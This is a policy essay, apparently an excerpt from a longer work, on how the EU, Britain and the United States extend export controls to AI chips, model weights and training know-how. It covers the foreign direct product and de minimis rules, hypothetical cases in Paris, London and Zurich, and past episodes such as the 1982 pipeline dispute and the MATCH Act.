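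Article 17 lets the Commission update the list within the scope of commitments that member states have accepted as members of the regimes. Member states normally accept such a commitment when the whole regime does. The Commission counted commitments that EU governments had accepted at Wassenaar even when the Arrangement as a whole had not adopted them. An exporter who challenged the list could argue that a blocked proposal is not a commitment under a regime, and the article's wording leaves some room for that argument.

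The Commission adopted the first such update on 8 September 2025, and it took effect on 15 November. Hogan Lovells describes it as the first to include items that the multilateral regimes had not agreed. But Agence Europe's *EU updates its list of dual-use items subject to export controls* (2025) reports the Commission's view that the update was "in line with the commitments made in the multilateral export control regimes". The items covered included quantum technology, semiconductors, advanced computing and high-temperature coatings.

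By the end of 2025, all 27 EU countries had the same controls on quantum computers and GAAFET know-how, and 26 of them belong to Wassenaar. Together with the United States, Britain, Canada, Japan, Norway, Australia and New Zealand, that meant at least 33 of Wassenaar's 42 members had listed quantum computers. The phrase "minus one" still exaggerates how many members have adopted the controls, but less than it did in 2024.

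The Commission used the same method again on 14 September 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) reports that the update combined decisions the regimes made in 2025 with "additional commitments accepted by EU Member States" within Wassenaar. The update added some advanced computing chips and electronic assemblies, including chips with one or more digital processing units. The 2025 list already covered some advanced chips, so the update extended an existing control.

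According to AEB's *Check your material master* (2026), the update took effect on 20 November 2026. Many of the other additions concern chipmaking, including equipment for depositing molybdenum and ruthenium or cleaning single wafers. A new control on know-how instead covers the development of compressors for gas turbine engines.

National control lists remain in use alongside the common EU list. Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026) reports that the Commission published a new compilation in July 2026, eight months after the first expanded EU list took effect. Governments can still control items that the common list does not yet cover, and exporters have to check both the national and EU lists.

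### Britain's parallel list

Britain has to coordinate with the United States and the EU without being part of either system. Its 2024 regulations, *Amendments to the Export Control Order 2008*, created three national entries, PL9013 to PL9015, for semiconductors, quantum computers and other emerging technologies. They also covered some advanced chips, and one condition is that the chip can exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more.

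The United States had set the same speed condition in its first controls on AI chips in October 2022, but dropped it a year later because Nvidia had designed versions of its chips that communicated more slowly to sell in China. Britain adopted the condition about five months after the Americans had dropped it. States that copy each other's lists also have to copy the corrections, and without a common procedure each government does this on its own schedule.

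In December 2025 Britain moved its national entries into its main dual-use list. The Export Control Joint Unit's *NTE 2025/30* (2025) explains that this brought Great Britain into line with Northern Ireland, where the EU list applies directly. Quantum computers are now listed under 4A506 and GAAFET know-how under 3E505. The corresponding American codes are 4A906 and 3E905, so an exporter can often find one from the other by swapping the 5 and the 9.

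The next British update closely followed the EU's. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Notice to exporters 2026/24* (2026) gave advance notice of it on 23 October 2026. Mr. Sanctions' *Notice to Exporters 2026/24* (2026) reproduces an updated notice, which states that the government laid the regulations before Parliament on 3 November and that they were due to take effect on 1 December. The regulations include the changes that the regimes agreed in 2025 and further controls on chipmaking equipment, advanced computing and specialised materials.

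The notice attributes the further controls to Britain's "wider international commitments". It doesn't say what these commitments are or which countries Britain made them to.

### Do any of these lists cover AI know-how?

None of the partners' lists appears to have an entry for AI training methods, model designs or data recipes. The British list has two entries related to AI, one for advanced chips and another, 4A507, for computers that contain them. Sweden's reference to AI was also about chips. The know-how entries are for physical products, such as quantum computers, GAAFET chips and ceramic coatings, and the IEC items in the American rule are similar. The United States listed the weights of some AI models in January 2025, but no partner appears to have copied that entry before BIS withdrew it.

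The London researchers can therefore send their memo out of Britain as freely as before 2024, unless a catch-all rule applies. The states have agreed outside Wassenaar to control know-how, but so far only for the hardware on which AI runs.

If governments adopted a shared entry on the training method, most of the laboratory's daily exchange of ideas would depend on which of them had joined. If Britain and the United States both listed the method and BIS recognised the British control, the San Francisco office could email the memo to London without applying for a licence. London would then need a British licence to send it to Beijing. Each office would also need a licence from its own government to send the memo to the Singapore office, unless Singapore adopted the entry too.

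### Speed, coverage and legitimacy

The main advantage of the method is that it produced controls, while Wassenaar has still not announced an entry on quantum computers. Once governments have agreed on a text, each can act quickly. The British regulations of 2026 were planned to start 39 days after the first public notice, and the EU's delegated acts took just under ten weeks in both 2025 and 2026. A Wassenaar proposal takes about nineteen months to become American law, even if every member accepts it in the first year.

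The group as a whole was much slower than its fastest members. Thirty months passed between Spain's entry in May 2023 and the EU list of November 2025, and the private negotiations must have started earlier. This is not obviously faster than Wassenaar in a normal year. The governments had also already discussed these technologies at Wassenaar, so a new subject such as AI know-how would probably take longer.

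Flexibility has similar limits. Governments can join more easily because they can choose which entries to adopt. In September 2024, for example, Germany qualified for the exception on quantum computers but not on the materials used to make them. Partial coverage may be good enough for equipment, because a buyer who can't get one essential machine may be unable to use the others. It is a more serious weakness for know-how, which may leak through a single country that lacks the control. CSIS reports that fewer than 40 countries are willing to enforce strict export controls, while nearly 150 have weak oversight.

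The objection that the smaller group is secretive also applies in part to Wassenaar, whose working papers are confidential and whose members have approved entries without consulting the people affected. But Wassenaar has published its criteria for new entries and announces its decisions in one place, while the smaller group does neither. An outsider has to compare several national laws to find out what the group's members agreed, and even then can't tell which government proposed the limit of 34 qubits or whether another objected.

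Consultation came late, as it had with intrusion software. The American rule took effect on the day BIS published it, and comments were due two months later. Outside Wassenaar, a government could at least correct its own control-list entry without the agreement of 41 others. But if it did so alone, its entry would no longer match its partners', and BIS might have to decide whether the controls were still equivalent.

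Part of the appeal of Wassenaar's lists to outsiders such as Singapore is their legitimacy, since they come from a broad group with no declared enemy. India, Turkey and South Africa helped to make those lists but were not among the partners that BIS recognised in 2024. The new controls are also harder to present as neutral. BIS requires licences worldwide but normally refuses applications for China. The law firm CMS (2025) sees the 2025 EU list as part of a broader economic security policy that treats quantum technology and semiconductors as strategic.

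The EU list may still help the controls spread beyond the group. Singapore has modelled its dual-use list on the EU's, so it could adopt the new entries in an ordinary update without joining an American-led group, though it could also leave them out. Japan's trade ministry suggested in April 2024 that it might cooperate more directly with Singapore, Malaysia and the Philippines on export controls, according to CSIS.

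Experts cited by CSIS regard the American licence exception as the future of export controls, because it lets countries join for one technology at a time. But some countries may choose not to join. CSIS expected that the United States might then return to "long-arm" measures, which apply American law to foreign companies whether or not their governments have agreed.

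## Can the United States control AI technology made in other countries?

Britain and the other allies have no export control that covers the London researchers' memo, but the United States may not have to wait for them to act. American export law already covers many items that foreign companies make in their own countries, either because the companies used American technology to make them or because the items contain American parts, software or know-how. In January 2025 BIS extended this authority to AI models trained abroad. BIS never enforced the rule, but its text is the best evidence of how the United States might try to control foreign AI. The rule fits model weights much better than ideas.

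### How the foreign direct product rule works

The foreign direct product (FDP) rule is a group of related rules in one section of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Each has two parts. The product scope describes the American technology or software used to make a foreign item and, in most versions, the kind of item made. The destination or end-user scope describes where the item is going, or who is buying or using it. A foreign item that meets both parts is "subject to the EAR" and, like an American item, may or may not need a licence.

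A "direct product" is the immediate result of using technology or software, and BIS's definition includes processes and services as well as goods. If a German company makes a lens from American drawings, the lens is a direct product of the drawings. A photograph taken through the lens is not, because it results from using the lens rather than the drawings.

Under the plant test, an item can also qualify if it comes from a factory, or a "major component" of a factory, that is itself a direct product of specified American technology. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* defines a major component as equipment essential to producing an item, including testing equipment. For example, a chip made in Taiwan to a Chinese company's design, with no American parts, can fall under American law if the factory etches it with a machine that an American company developed.

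### From technical data to Huawei

The foreign direct product (FDP) rule dates from 1959, when the United States wanted to control what foreigners made with exported technical data, the older term for technology. The modern version of that control is the National Security FDP rule. It covers foreign items made with American technology so sensitive that the recipient must give written assurances about what will happen to it. The rule applies only if the item is on the control list for national security reasons and is going to a country such as China, Russia or Iran.

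In 2020 the United States adapted the rule for use against Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. Huawei was already on the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that exporters need a licence to supply with American items, but it could still order chips from Asian factories that used American equipment. BIS's *Foreign Direct Product Rules*, a set of questions and answers, dates the current version to August 2020. This version covers even non-sensitive foreign items if they are made using certain American technology or software, or in a plant built with it, and the seller knows that Huawei is involved in the sale or will use the items in its own products.

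The US foreign direct product rule can apply even to ordinary goods made abroad. Seagate legally shipped machines to Singapore and used them to make hard disk drives that were not on any control list. But the machines were direct products of listed American technology, so the rule applied to the drives when Seagate sold them to Huawei. In 2023 Seagate agreed to pay a $300 million penalty.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved the foreign direct product (FDP) rules into a single section in February 2022, according to Global Compliance News' *United States BIS issues final rule to clarify reorganize and correct* (2022). The official notice in the Federal Register (2022) clarified that the definition of a major component applies to all the FDP rules, not just the one for Huawei. BIS added an FDP rule for advanced chips that October and two more in December 2024. Squire Patton Boggs'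 *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* describes the December additions as part of an effort to delay China's development of advanced AI and its own chip industry.

BIS's *Section 734.9 Foreign "Direct Product" Rules (FDPR)* (2024) sorts the rules by input, output and destination. The table below uses the same categories for the four most relevant rules, including the later one on model weights.

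| FDP rule | What the maker must have used | What the maker must have produced | Where it must be going |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Security | American technology or software that requires written assurances, or a plant based on such technology | An item listed for national security reasons | Countries such as China, Russia and Iran |
| Entity List (Huawei) | Listed technology or software for electronics, computers or telecommunications, or a plant based on it | Anything | Huawei and other companies with the same marking on the Entity List |
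| Advanced computing | A similar list of technology and software, or a plant based on it | Advanced chips, computers containing them, or technology for either | Anywhere |
| Model weights (2025, now withdrawn) | Advanced chips or servers subject to US export law | Closed weights trained with at least 10^26 operations | Anywhere |

The advanced computing rule covers some know-how. If engineers in Seoul use listed American software to work out how to manufacture an advanced chip, their drawings can fall under American law even if the software is the only American contribution. BIS therefore doesn't need a new legal theory to apply an FDP rule to foreign technology, but it would need a control list entry describing the technology and a convincing account of how American technology produced it.

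### American content in foreign items

The de minimis rule covers foreign items based on what they contain rather than how they were made. An item falls under American law if controlled American content makes up more than a set share of its value. The limit is 25% for most destinations, including China, and 10% for a few embargoed ones, such as Iran and North Korea. Content is generally "controlled" if it would need a licence to be sent to that destination by itself.

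Under the guidance reproduced by CustomsMobile, the American share of a foreign item is the value of its controlled American content divided by the value of the item, expressed as a percentage. If a French drone costs $10,000 and contains $2,000 of controlled American parts, the share is 20%. The maker can sell it to China without an American licence under this rule, but not to Iran.

The rule also covers foreign technology, or know-how, that is "commingled with or drawn from" controlled American technology. A company must send BIS a one-time report before it relies on the 10% or 25% limit for technology.

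For some items, the regulations set no minimum share of American content. They cover foreign encryption technology that incorporates any amount of certain American encryption technology. They also cover certain know-how for gas turbine engines, including jet engines, if someone abroad has "redrawn, used, consulted, or otherwise commingled" it. BIS could write the same provision for a training method.

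The two rules are independent. A Taiwanese chip with no American content can fall under the FDP rule, and a French drone made without American machines can fall under the de minimis rule.

### The control on foreign-made model weights

The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, required a licence or an exception to export weights covered by ECCN 4E091 to any destination. The weights of models below the 10^26 threshold were already stored around the world, so BIS thought controlling them would achieve nothing.

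BIS said it controlled weights instead of know-how because model designs and code are often public or fairly easy to reverse-engineer, and because a rival that has them still can't train a strong model without thousands of advanced chips. But elsewhere in the rule, BIS attributed the lead of closed models partly to "proprietary algorithmic advances", which let their developers get more capability from the same amount of computing.

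The rule exempted published weights. It also exempted any closed model trained with less computing than it would take to match the best published model, since there would be little reason to steal a model weaker than one anyone could download. The threshold for control would therefore have risen as published models improved. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models lag the leading models by four months, so the weights of a typical leading model might have needed a licence for only a few months after release.

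A control on model weights made in the United States would have left out foreign developers, so the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added a foreign direct product (FDP) rule. The rule treated a data centre as a plant and the chips and servers in it as major components. According to the archived regulatory text in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), the plant only had to be "subject to the EAR" and fall under one of nine control-list entries for advanced chips and computers. The rule applied whether or not the plant's owner was American. Later fine-tuning on other equipment would not have removed the weights from the rule.

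BIS exempted much of the trade between allies. Companies with headquarters in the United States or 18 other places could receive the weights under a licence exception if they met security conditions for storing them. They could hold the weights almost anywhere except China and other countries under an American arms embargo. The 18 places were Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan. BIS would normally refuse licences for the weights to companies based anywhere else, though those companies could still use the models online.

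Seventeen of the EU's 27 members, including Poland, Portugal and Austria, were not on the Diffusion Rule's list of countries exempt from its chip limits. Neither were Switzerland, Singapore, India and Israel. These countries complained mainly about the limits, which were set by default at 790 million units of "total processing performance" per country between 2025 and 2027, or about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Some smaller orders didn't count towards the limit, and a country could double it by giving the United States security assurances.

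The European Commission said on the day of the announcement that it was concerned about the limits on some member states, and that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. The rule divided the single market, since a company in Munich could buy chips freely but one across the border in Salzburg could not. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI* (2025) reported within days that both allies and American AI companies were pushing back.

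Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS announced two days before that deadline that it would withdraw the rule, according to Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). BIS cited foreign governments' objections as one of its reasons, saying the rule would have harmed relations with dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status".

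The formal withdrawal took another eighteen months. Until then, the licence requirement for weights remained in the regulations, and Morrison Foerster notes that companies were unsure which parts of the rule were still valid. The November 2026 rule removed ECCN 4E091, so the FDP rule for weights no longer applied to anything and the United States gave up its claim to control weights trained abroad. It still claims control over the foreign-made chips used to train them, because the November rule kept the worldwide scope of the FDP rule for advanced chips.

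BIS says the Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced", so the theory behind its control on model weights is also untested. No company has had to prove how many operations it used, and no court has had to decide whether a data centre is a plant.

### Weights trained in Paris

Suppose that a French company trained a closed model in Paris in early 2025, using 3 × 10^26 operations on Nvidia chips made in Taiwan. No Americans worked on it and the weights never left France. Under the Diffusion Rule, the weights would still have been subject to American law:

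1. The Taiwanese factory made the chips using American technology, so the FDP rule for advanced chips covered them.
2. The company needed the chips to train the model, so they were major components of the plant.
3. The plant produced weights that met the definition in ECCN 4E091.
4. The FDP rule for weights applied to every destination.

The company could have sent the weights to its own offices in London or Singapore under the exception for allies, if it stored them securely. It would have needed a licence to send them to a Singaporean company or to Beijing, and BIS would normally have refused in either case. But the company could have published the weights without a licence, which would have made them available in both Singapore and Beijing.

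The connection to American technology has many steps, but it can be checked. Nvidia knows which chips it sold to whom, and the data centre's records should show roughly how many operations the training run used. The chips also produced the model in a fairly literal sense, because its weights are numbers that the chips calculated. If the company had trained the model on chips made without American technology, there would have been no connection.

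Since November 2026 the French company hasn't needed an American licence under the weights rule, but it should still be careful about selling to Huawei. The Entity List rule can cover any item, listed or not, and uses the same definition of a major component. BIS could therefore argue that weights trained on Nvidia chips need a licence if Huawei is the buyer. BIS doesn't appear to have made this argument, and a court might reject it, because the Diffusion Rule described chips as major components only for the purposes of that rule.

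### A method derived in London

In the next example, BIS has listed the San Francisco laboratory's training method and Britain has not. The London office receives the ten-page memo lawfully. Over the summer, its researchers develop their own method, which keeps one step from the memo and replaces the rest. They want to send the new method to a partner in Beijing.

The strongest American claim here comes from BIS's guidance on mixed technology rather than the FDP rule. The guidance states that American technology keeps its American origin when people abroad redraw, use or consult it, or mix it with technology from elsewhere. In the copy published by Chan Robles, a law library, the passage goes on to discuss "subsequent or similar technical data" for designing, building and running plants or equipment, which is an awkward description of a method for training a language model. But BIS could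 rewrite the passage, and the de minimis rule isn't limited to data for plants or equipment.

The London researchers therefore have to work out how much of their method's value comes from the memo. BIS lets companies use market prices, prices from comparable deals, or production costs plus overhead and profit. A secret training method has no market price, and the other two approaches can lead to opposite answers.

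Suppose that San Francisco spent $1 million developing the borrowed step and London spent $4 million on the rest. By cost, the American share is 20%, which is below the limit for China. But if the borrowed step cuts the cost of a $100 million training run to $33.3 million, and London's additions cut it further to $30 million, the borrowed step accounts for $66.7 million of the $70 million saved. By savings, the American share is 95%. BIS could avoid arguments over which measure to use by removing the minimum share, as it did for turbine know-how.

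An FDP rule would be a worse fit. BIS would have to name the San Francisco method as the input and describe the foreign methods that count as outputs. A method might qualify as a "process", but a direct product has to be an immediate result. The immediate result of using a training method is a trained model, whereas London's method came from people who read the memo, disagreed with parts of it and tried other things.

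BIS would do better to write an FDP rule for models trained with the listed method. The weights of such a model are a direct product of the method, much as the German lens is a direct product of American drawings. But the rule would control only what London makes with the idea, so London could still explain its own method to Beijing.

### What BIS would have to prove

In a case against the London office, BIS would first need evidence, perhaps from email logs, that someone there saw the memo before the team developed its own method. BIS would then have to show that the London method uses the controlled part of the memo, which under the General Technology Note is only the part peculiarly responsible for the controlled result. It would also have to address the possibility that the team found the same step in a published paper, learned it from a competitor or worked it out independently. Unless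 BIS had removed the minimum share, the parties would then argue about value.

Makers of physical goods can more easily establish where a product came from. A chip supplier can sign a certificate, based on a BIS template, stating that a product would fall under the FDP rules if it went to certain buyers. An equivalent certificate for an engineer's knowledge would have to cover everything the engineer has read or heard, and nobody could honestly sign that.

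The connection weakens as the knowledge becomes more general. After two years in San Francisco, an engineer may know that one type of experiment usually fails and that another is worth the money. Under American regulations in the 1990s, applying abroad "personal knowledge or technical experience" acquired in the United States counted as a release of technology. The current definition doesn't include this. It covers an engineer who explains a controlled method to colleagues, but not one who has only gained better judgment.

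Companies might be cautious even if BIS could rarely prove a case. The regulations make the exporter responsible for calculating the American share and keeping the records. BIS can also notify a company that particular foreign-made items fall under an FDP rule, including by telephone, with written confirmation within two working days. To keep US controls from applying to its own research, a London laboratory might decide not to read memos from San Francisco. That would work against the control's aim of helping allies stay ahead of China.

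### A method found in Zurich

A team in Zurich discovers the same threefold saving without seeing the memo or talking to anyone who has. Its method is not of American origin and contains no American technology, so the de minimis rule does not apply. The method is also not a direct product of the San Francisco laboratory's work.

However, the team probably tested the method on Nvidia chips, which gives BIS one possible argument. If BIS listed training methods and wrote an FDP rule for them like its rule for model weights, it could argue that the chips were a "major component" of the plant that produced the method, because the definition of that term includes testing equipment.

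The argument is weak, because the researchers may have written the whole method on a whiteboard before they used a computer. They used the chips to confirm that it worked, but the chips didn't produce the method the way they produce weights. BIS would have a better case if an AI system running on those chips had found the method by trying thousands of variations. As AI does more of the research, it may become harder to tell whether equipment was used to test an idea or to produce it.

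If the argument succeeded, American law would apply far too broadly. Most AI researchers outside China use chips that depend on American technology, so nearly any useful discovery about training could be covered. A Swiss university could usually avoid the control by publishing its results, because American rules exempt published research. The control would then apply mainly to researchers who kept their results secret, and would give them a reason to publish.

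The United States could instead regulate its own citizens. The regulations already restrict what "US persons" may do anywhere in the world in connection with missiles, weapons of mass destruction and certain military-intelligence uses. If one of the Zurich researchers is American, a similar rule could forbid that person to help a Chinese company apply the method. BIS would have to prove only that the researcher helped the company, not where the method came from. But the rule wouldn't bind the researcher's Swiss colleagues, who know the same method.

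### Is it legal to control foreign technology this way?

International law generally lets a state regulate conduct in its own territory, conduct by its own nationals, and conduct abroad that has substantial effects at home. A French company that sends model weights trained in France to a customer in Singapore is not American and is not acting in the United States. Opponents of the foreign direct product (FDP) rules argue that using American technology to produce the weights doesn't give the United States jurisdiction over the transfer. European governments made a similar objection during the 1982 dispute over a Soviet gas pipeline.

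The United States relies mainly on the "protective principle", which allows a state to regulate some foreign conduct directed against its security, such as espionage or counterfeiting its currency. Few people would object to applying this principle to missile parts, but it is harder to apply to the Entity List rules, which can cover a robot vacuum cleaner or an old laptop if the buyer is Huawei.

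Governments have wide but not unlimited freedom to decide what their security requires. In 2019 a World Trade Organization (WTO) panel, in a case between Ukraine and Russia, found that a state must invoke security in good faith and can't simply relabel a trade interest as a security one. Critics of the FDP rules point to the Affiliates Rule of September 2025, which extended Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones. The United States suspended the rule that November as part of a deal in which China eased its limits on rare earth exports. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension to 10 January 2027. The deal suggests the rule was useful for bargaining, but it doesn't prove bad faith, because governments also negotiate over weapons they consider essential.

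In its national security case for the control on model weights, BIS argued that a powerful model could help someone make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and that the danger was the same wherever the developer had trained it. A single theft could be enough to create this danger, because the thief could make unlimited copies of the weights. A control only on American-trained weights would have left this risk in place and given developers a reason to train abroad.

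Supporters can add that nobody has to use American chips, and that those who do can expect conditions. This argument is less persuasive than it sounds, because developers outside China have few good alternatives and the weights rule would have applied to models trained on chips bought before the rule existed.

The security argument is strongest for the Paris weights, because the rule described a particular kind of dangerous item and American technology helped to make it. For the London method, the United States could at least say that someone was passing on an American secret. In Zurich, it would be claiming authority over a Swiss idea with many harmless uses on the grounds that the researchers had tested it on Nvidia chips. It would have to rely almost entirely on the protective principle, and publishing or selling a cheaper way to train models is not obviously conduct directed against American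 security.

American law also sets some limits. The Export Control Reform Act authorises controls on items "subject to the jurisdiction of the United States", but doesn't define how far that jurisdiction extends. Under the Act, the government should use unilateral controls only to protect specific security and foreign policy interests. A company could argue that a control on ideas developed independently abroad goes beyond both provisions. But American judges rarely overrule the government on national security, and in a 2022 case about the Entity List, a federal appeals court interpreted the Commerce Department's powers broadly.

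Foreign governments have even less chance of getting an effective ruling. The International Court of Justice would need American consent to hear the case. A WTO panel could rule against the United States, but the United States could keep the ruling from taking effect by appealing to the organisation's Appellate Body, which has no judges because Washington has blocked their appointment. Whether the FDP rule works abroad therefore depends more on whether foreign companies think they can do without American chips, software and customers than on what a court would decide.

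## Do allies and third countries follow US controls?

A foreign laboratory has more reason to obey a US export control when its own government supports the control than when its government objects. The United States has asked other governments to follow its export controls many times, with mixed results. The table compares five episodes.

| Episode | What Washington wanted | Pressure | Response | Result |
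|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet gas pipeline, 1982 | European companies to stop supplying equipment | American law applied to subsidiaries and licensees in Europe | Britain and France told companies to deliver | The United States lifted the ban within five months |
| Russia, 2022 | Controls similar to its own | FDP rules, with exemptions for countries that aligned | 37 countries qualified by April | Wide alignment, but Russia bought through other countries |
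| Chipmaking machines, 2023 | Japan and the Netherlands to limit sales to China | Private talks, with American law in reserve | Both adopted national controls | Limits on advanced machines, disputes over older ones and servicing |
| Remote access to AI chips, 2026 | Foreign data centres to stop serving Chinese companies without a licence | Licence requirements and threats against governments that tolerate evasion | Southeast Asian governments promised scrutiny or studied the rule | Too early to judge |
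| MATCH Act, pending in 2026 | Allies to match American controls on chipmaking machines within 150 days | American controls on allied exports if they don't | The Netherlands and other EU countries objected | Not law by 8 December |

### The Soviet gas pipeline

In the early 1980s, European companies had contracts to supply pipes, turbines and compressors for a pipeline that would bring Siberian gas to western Europe. The Reagan administration opposed the project because it would earn Moscow hard currency and make American allies depend on Soviet gas. In December 1981, after Poland's communist government imposed martial law, the United States stopped American companies from supplying equipment for the pipeline.

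This left the European suppliers free to continue, and several of them built turbines to General Electric's designs under licence. On 18 June 1982 President Reagan extended the ban to foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign companies that used American technology under licence. The extension applied even to contracts signed before the ban. American officials argued that many licensees had promised in their contracts to obey US export rules. The European Community replied that a private contract couldn't give the US government authority over companies in Europe.

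Britain used its Protection of Trading Interests Act 1980 to forbid four companies, including the turbine maker John Brown, from complying with the US controls. France ordered Dresser France, a subsidiary of a Texas company, to deliver its compressors. The companies could not obey one government without breaking the other's law. When Dresser France made the delivery, the United States cut it off from American goods and technology, and later imposed similar penalties on John Brown and others.

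In the best-known case, Sensor Nederland, the Dutch subsidiary of a Houston company, agreed to sell a French buyer 2,400 strings of geophones, which detect ground vibrations. It then refused to deliver them because they were going to the Soviet Union. In September 1982 the district court in The Hague ordered Sensor to deliver or pay 10,000 guilders a day. The court held that Sensor was a Dutch company regardless of who owned it, and that the sale did not threaten American security or have direct effects in the United States that would justify American jurisdiction.

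The ruling is a modest precedent because it came from a lower court in urgent proceedings and concerned a subsidiary rather than a licensee. But the court's reasoning on security and effects would apply equally to a company whose only American connection was its technology.

Reagan lifted the ban on 13 November 1982. He announced an understanding with the allies to study trade with the Soviet bloc and strengthen existing controls, although France said it was not a party to any such agreement. Siberian gas reached western Europe through the pipeline in 1984.

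The allies resisted mainly because they did not share the aim. They wanted the gas and the jobs, and the American position looked inconsistent, since Reagan had ended an embargo on American grain sales to the Soviet Union in April 1981 but was now blocking sales of European equipment. American companies had also lost business under the original ban. Caterpillar lost a large order for pipelaying machines to its Japanese competitor Komatsu, an early case of what officials now call backfilling, or supplying a buyer with goods that another country's controls have blocked.

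### Russia in 2022

When Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, BIS restricted exports of chips, computers, telecommunications equipment and many other goods to Russia. It also wrote two FDP rules that applied these restrictions to foreign goods made with American technology, but it exempted countries that had adopted or promised substantially similar controls. A company in Munich would therefore deal with German officials under EU law rather than with BIS.

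The first list of exempt countries included 32: the 27 EU members, Britain, Canada, Japan, Australia and New Zealand. South Korea was left out because it had been slower to commit itself, so its manufacturers might have needed US permission to sell Korean goods. The South Korean government sent its trade minister to Washington and promised matching controls, and the United States agreed to an exemption about a week after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Norway, Switzerland, Iceland and Liechtenstein joined the list in April. BIS later used a similar idea in License Exception IEC.

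The exemption made it easier for allies to join, but it probably wasn't why most of them did. European governments saw the invasion as a threat to themselves and were preparing their own sanctions before the American rule appeared. South Korea is better evidence that the threat of FDP rules can speed up a government's decision, though it too had already condemned the invasion.

China, India, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates did not adopt equivalent controls. American law still covered many of the goods that passed through these countries, but Russia found intermediaries. The Kyiv School of Economics estimated that in the first ten months of 2023, Russia's imports of goods useful for its weapons were only about 10% below their pre-sanctions level, although Russia often had to pay more for them.

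In December 2023 the United States threatened to cut off foreign banks that handled payments for Russia's military industry. Many banks in Turkey and China then delayed or refused Russian payments, even though their governments had not changed their export laws. A bank that needs dollars has a strong reason to comply, and its own government can't easily force it to take the risk.

### Chipmaking machines from Japan and the Netherlands

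In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced chipmaking equipment to China without waiting for its allies. American manufacturers such as Applied Materials complained that their competitors could take the business. In January 2023 Japan and the Netherlands agreed to introduce controls of their own, but the three governments didn't publish the terms.

Japan added 23 types of equipment to its control list, effective 23 July 2023. The Dutch controls took effect on 1 September and covered ASML's more advanced "immersion" lithography machines, which use deep ultraviolet light and a layer of water to print circuits on chips. Neither government named China in its rule, and both cited their own security as the reason for their decisions.

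Chinese factories used the delay between the announcement and an enforceable rule to stock up on machines. China's share of ASML's system sales rose from 14% in 2022 to 29% in 2023, though some of these purchases were of older models that nobody planned to restrict.

The three countries also disagreed about which machines to include. In October 2023 the United States claimed authority over two older ASML models, the 1970i and 1980i, when they were going to advanced Chinese factories. The rule applied to machines with any amount of American content, but only if the exporting country did not control them itself. The Netherlands added both models to its own control list in September 2024, and ASML then applied for licences to The Hague instead of Washington. The Dutch government accepted much of the American restriction but regained the right to decide on licences.

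BIS rewarded this kind of alignment in December 2024, when it wrote new FDP rules for chipmaking equipment but exempted exports from Japan and the Netherlands. South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore and Israel did not get the exemption.

The main remaining disagreement is about machines already in China. The Vandenberg Coalition's *MATCH Act Primer* (2026), which supports stricter controls, counts hundreds of Dutch immersion machines there and notes that they need constant servicing. Since 2022 the United States has barred Americans from supporting advanced chip production in China without a licence. ASML stopped using its American staff for this work, but the ban did not cover staff of other nationalities. The Coalition exaggerates in suggesting that allied companies face no comparable restrictions, but it is right that the allied controls are narrower.

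### The AI Action Plan

The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (AGORA, 2025), published in July, urges allies to follow American export controls and not to backfill. If they do backfill, it recommends using the FDP rule and "secondary tariffs", which are taxes on imports from one country because of its dealings with another.

The plan calls for plurilateral controls covering the whole "AI tech stack", from chips to models and applications, so that the United States doesn't have to rely solely on "multilateral treaty bodies". These should include all existing and future American controls. Allies would be agreeing to restrictions that nobody has written yet, which is a lot to ask. The plan proposes no control on training methods. It does call for governments to coordinate the protection of basic research and higher education, which is probably the closest it comes to a common policy on AI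 know-how.

The law firm Baker McKenzie (2025) calls the approach "carrot and stick" and says the plan has no legal force until agencies act on it. Another law firm, Crowell & Moring, expects the main targets to be Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea (CM Trade Law blog, 2025).

Secondary tariffs may be harder to impose than the plan implies. In August 2025 the United States used an emergency powers law to impose one on India for buying Russian oil. The Supreme Court ruled in February 2026 that this law doesn't authorise tariffs, so a president would need a different legal basis for the next one.

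### A deadline for allies

Members of Congress went further in April 2026 with a bill that would make the threat automatic. The *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), or MATCH Act, concerns chipmaking equipment rather than AI models. As introduced in the House, it would work in this order:

1. American officials would immediately ask allied countries that make the equipment to adopt matching controls, with a policy of refusing licences.
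2. After 150 days, they would either certify to Congress that every such ally had done so or list the ones that had not.
3. The United States would then impose its own controls on covered exports from the countries on the list, and on servicing at the covered Chinese factories.
4. If an ally later adopted matching controls, officials could lift the American ones. They would have to restore them if the ally weakened its rules.

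Officials could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if an ally was taking "concrete, verifiable steps". The law would expire after five years.

The bill covers all immersion lithography machines, whatever their performance, so it would end the argument over individual ASML models. It would also stop sales of this equipment to nearly every factory in China, except existing foreign-owned ones. The covered factories include any run by five named Chinese chip companies, according to the Senate sponsor's office (Office of Senator Ricketts, 2026).

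The bill claims very broad jurisdiction to reach allied companies. It would cover a foreign machine that had any controlled American content, or that contained a chip presumed to have been designed or made with American technology. The second condition describes most machines with a modern computer inside. According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, the United States could cut off ASML or Tokyo Electron from American technology, fine them or seize their assets if they kept servicing the machines.

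The ban on servicing would also restrict know-how, including training, remote troubleshooting, technical assistance and the "transfer of industry best practices for maintenance". A Dutch engineer in Eindhoven could break American law by explaining over a video call how to adjust a machine in Shanghai.

The 150-day deadline would be tight even for a willing ally. After the agreement of January 2023, Japan took about 177 days to bring its controls into force and the Netherlands took about 217. Both would have missed the deadline, but the 90-day extension would have given either enough time.

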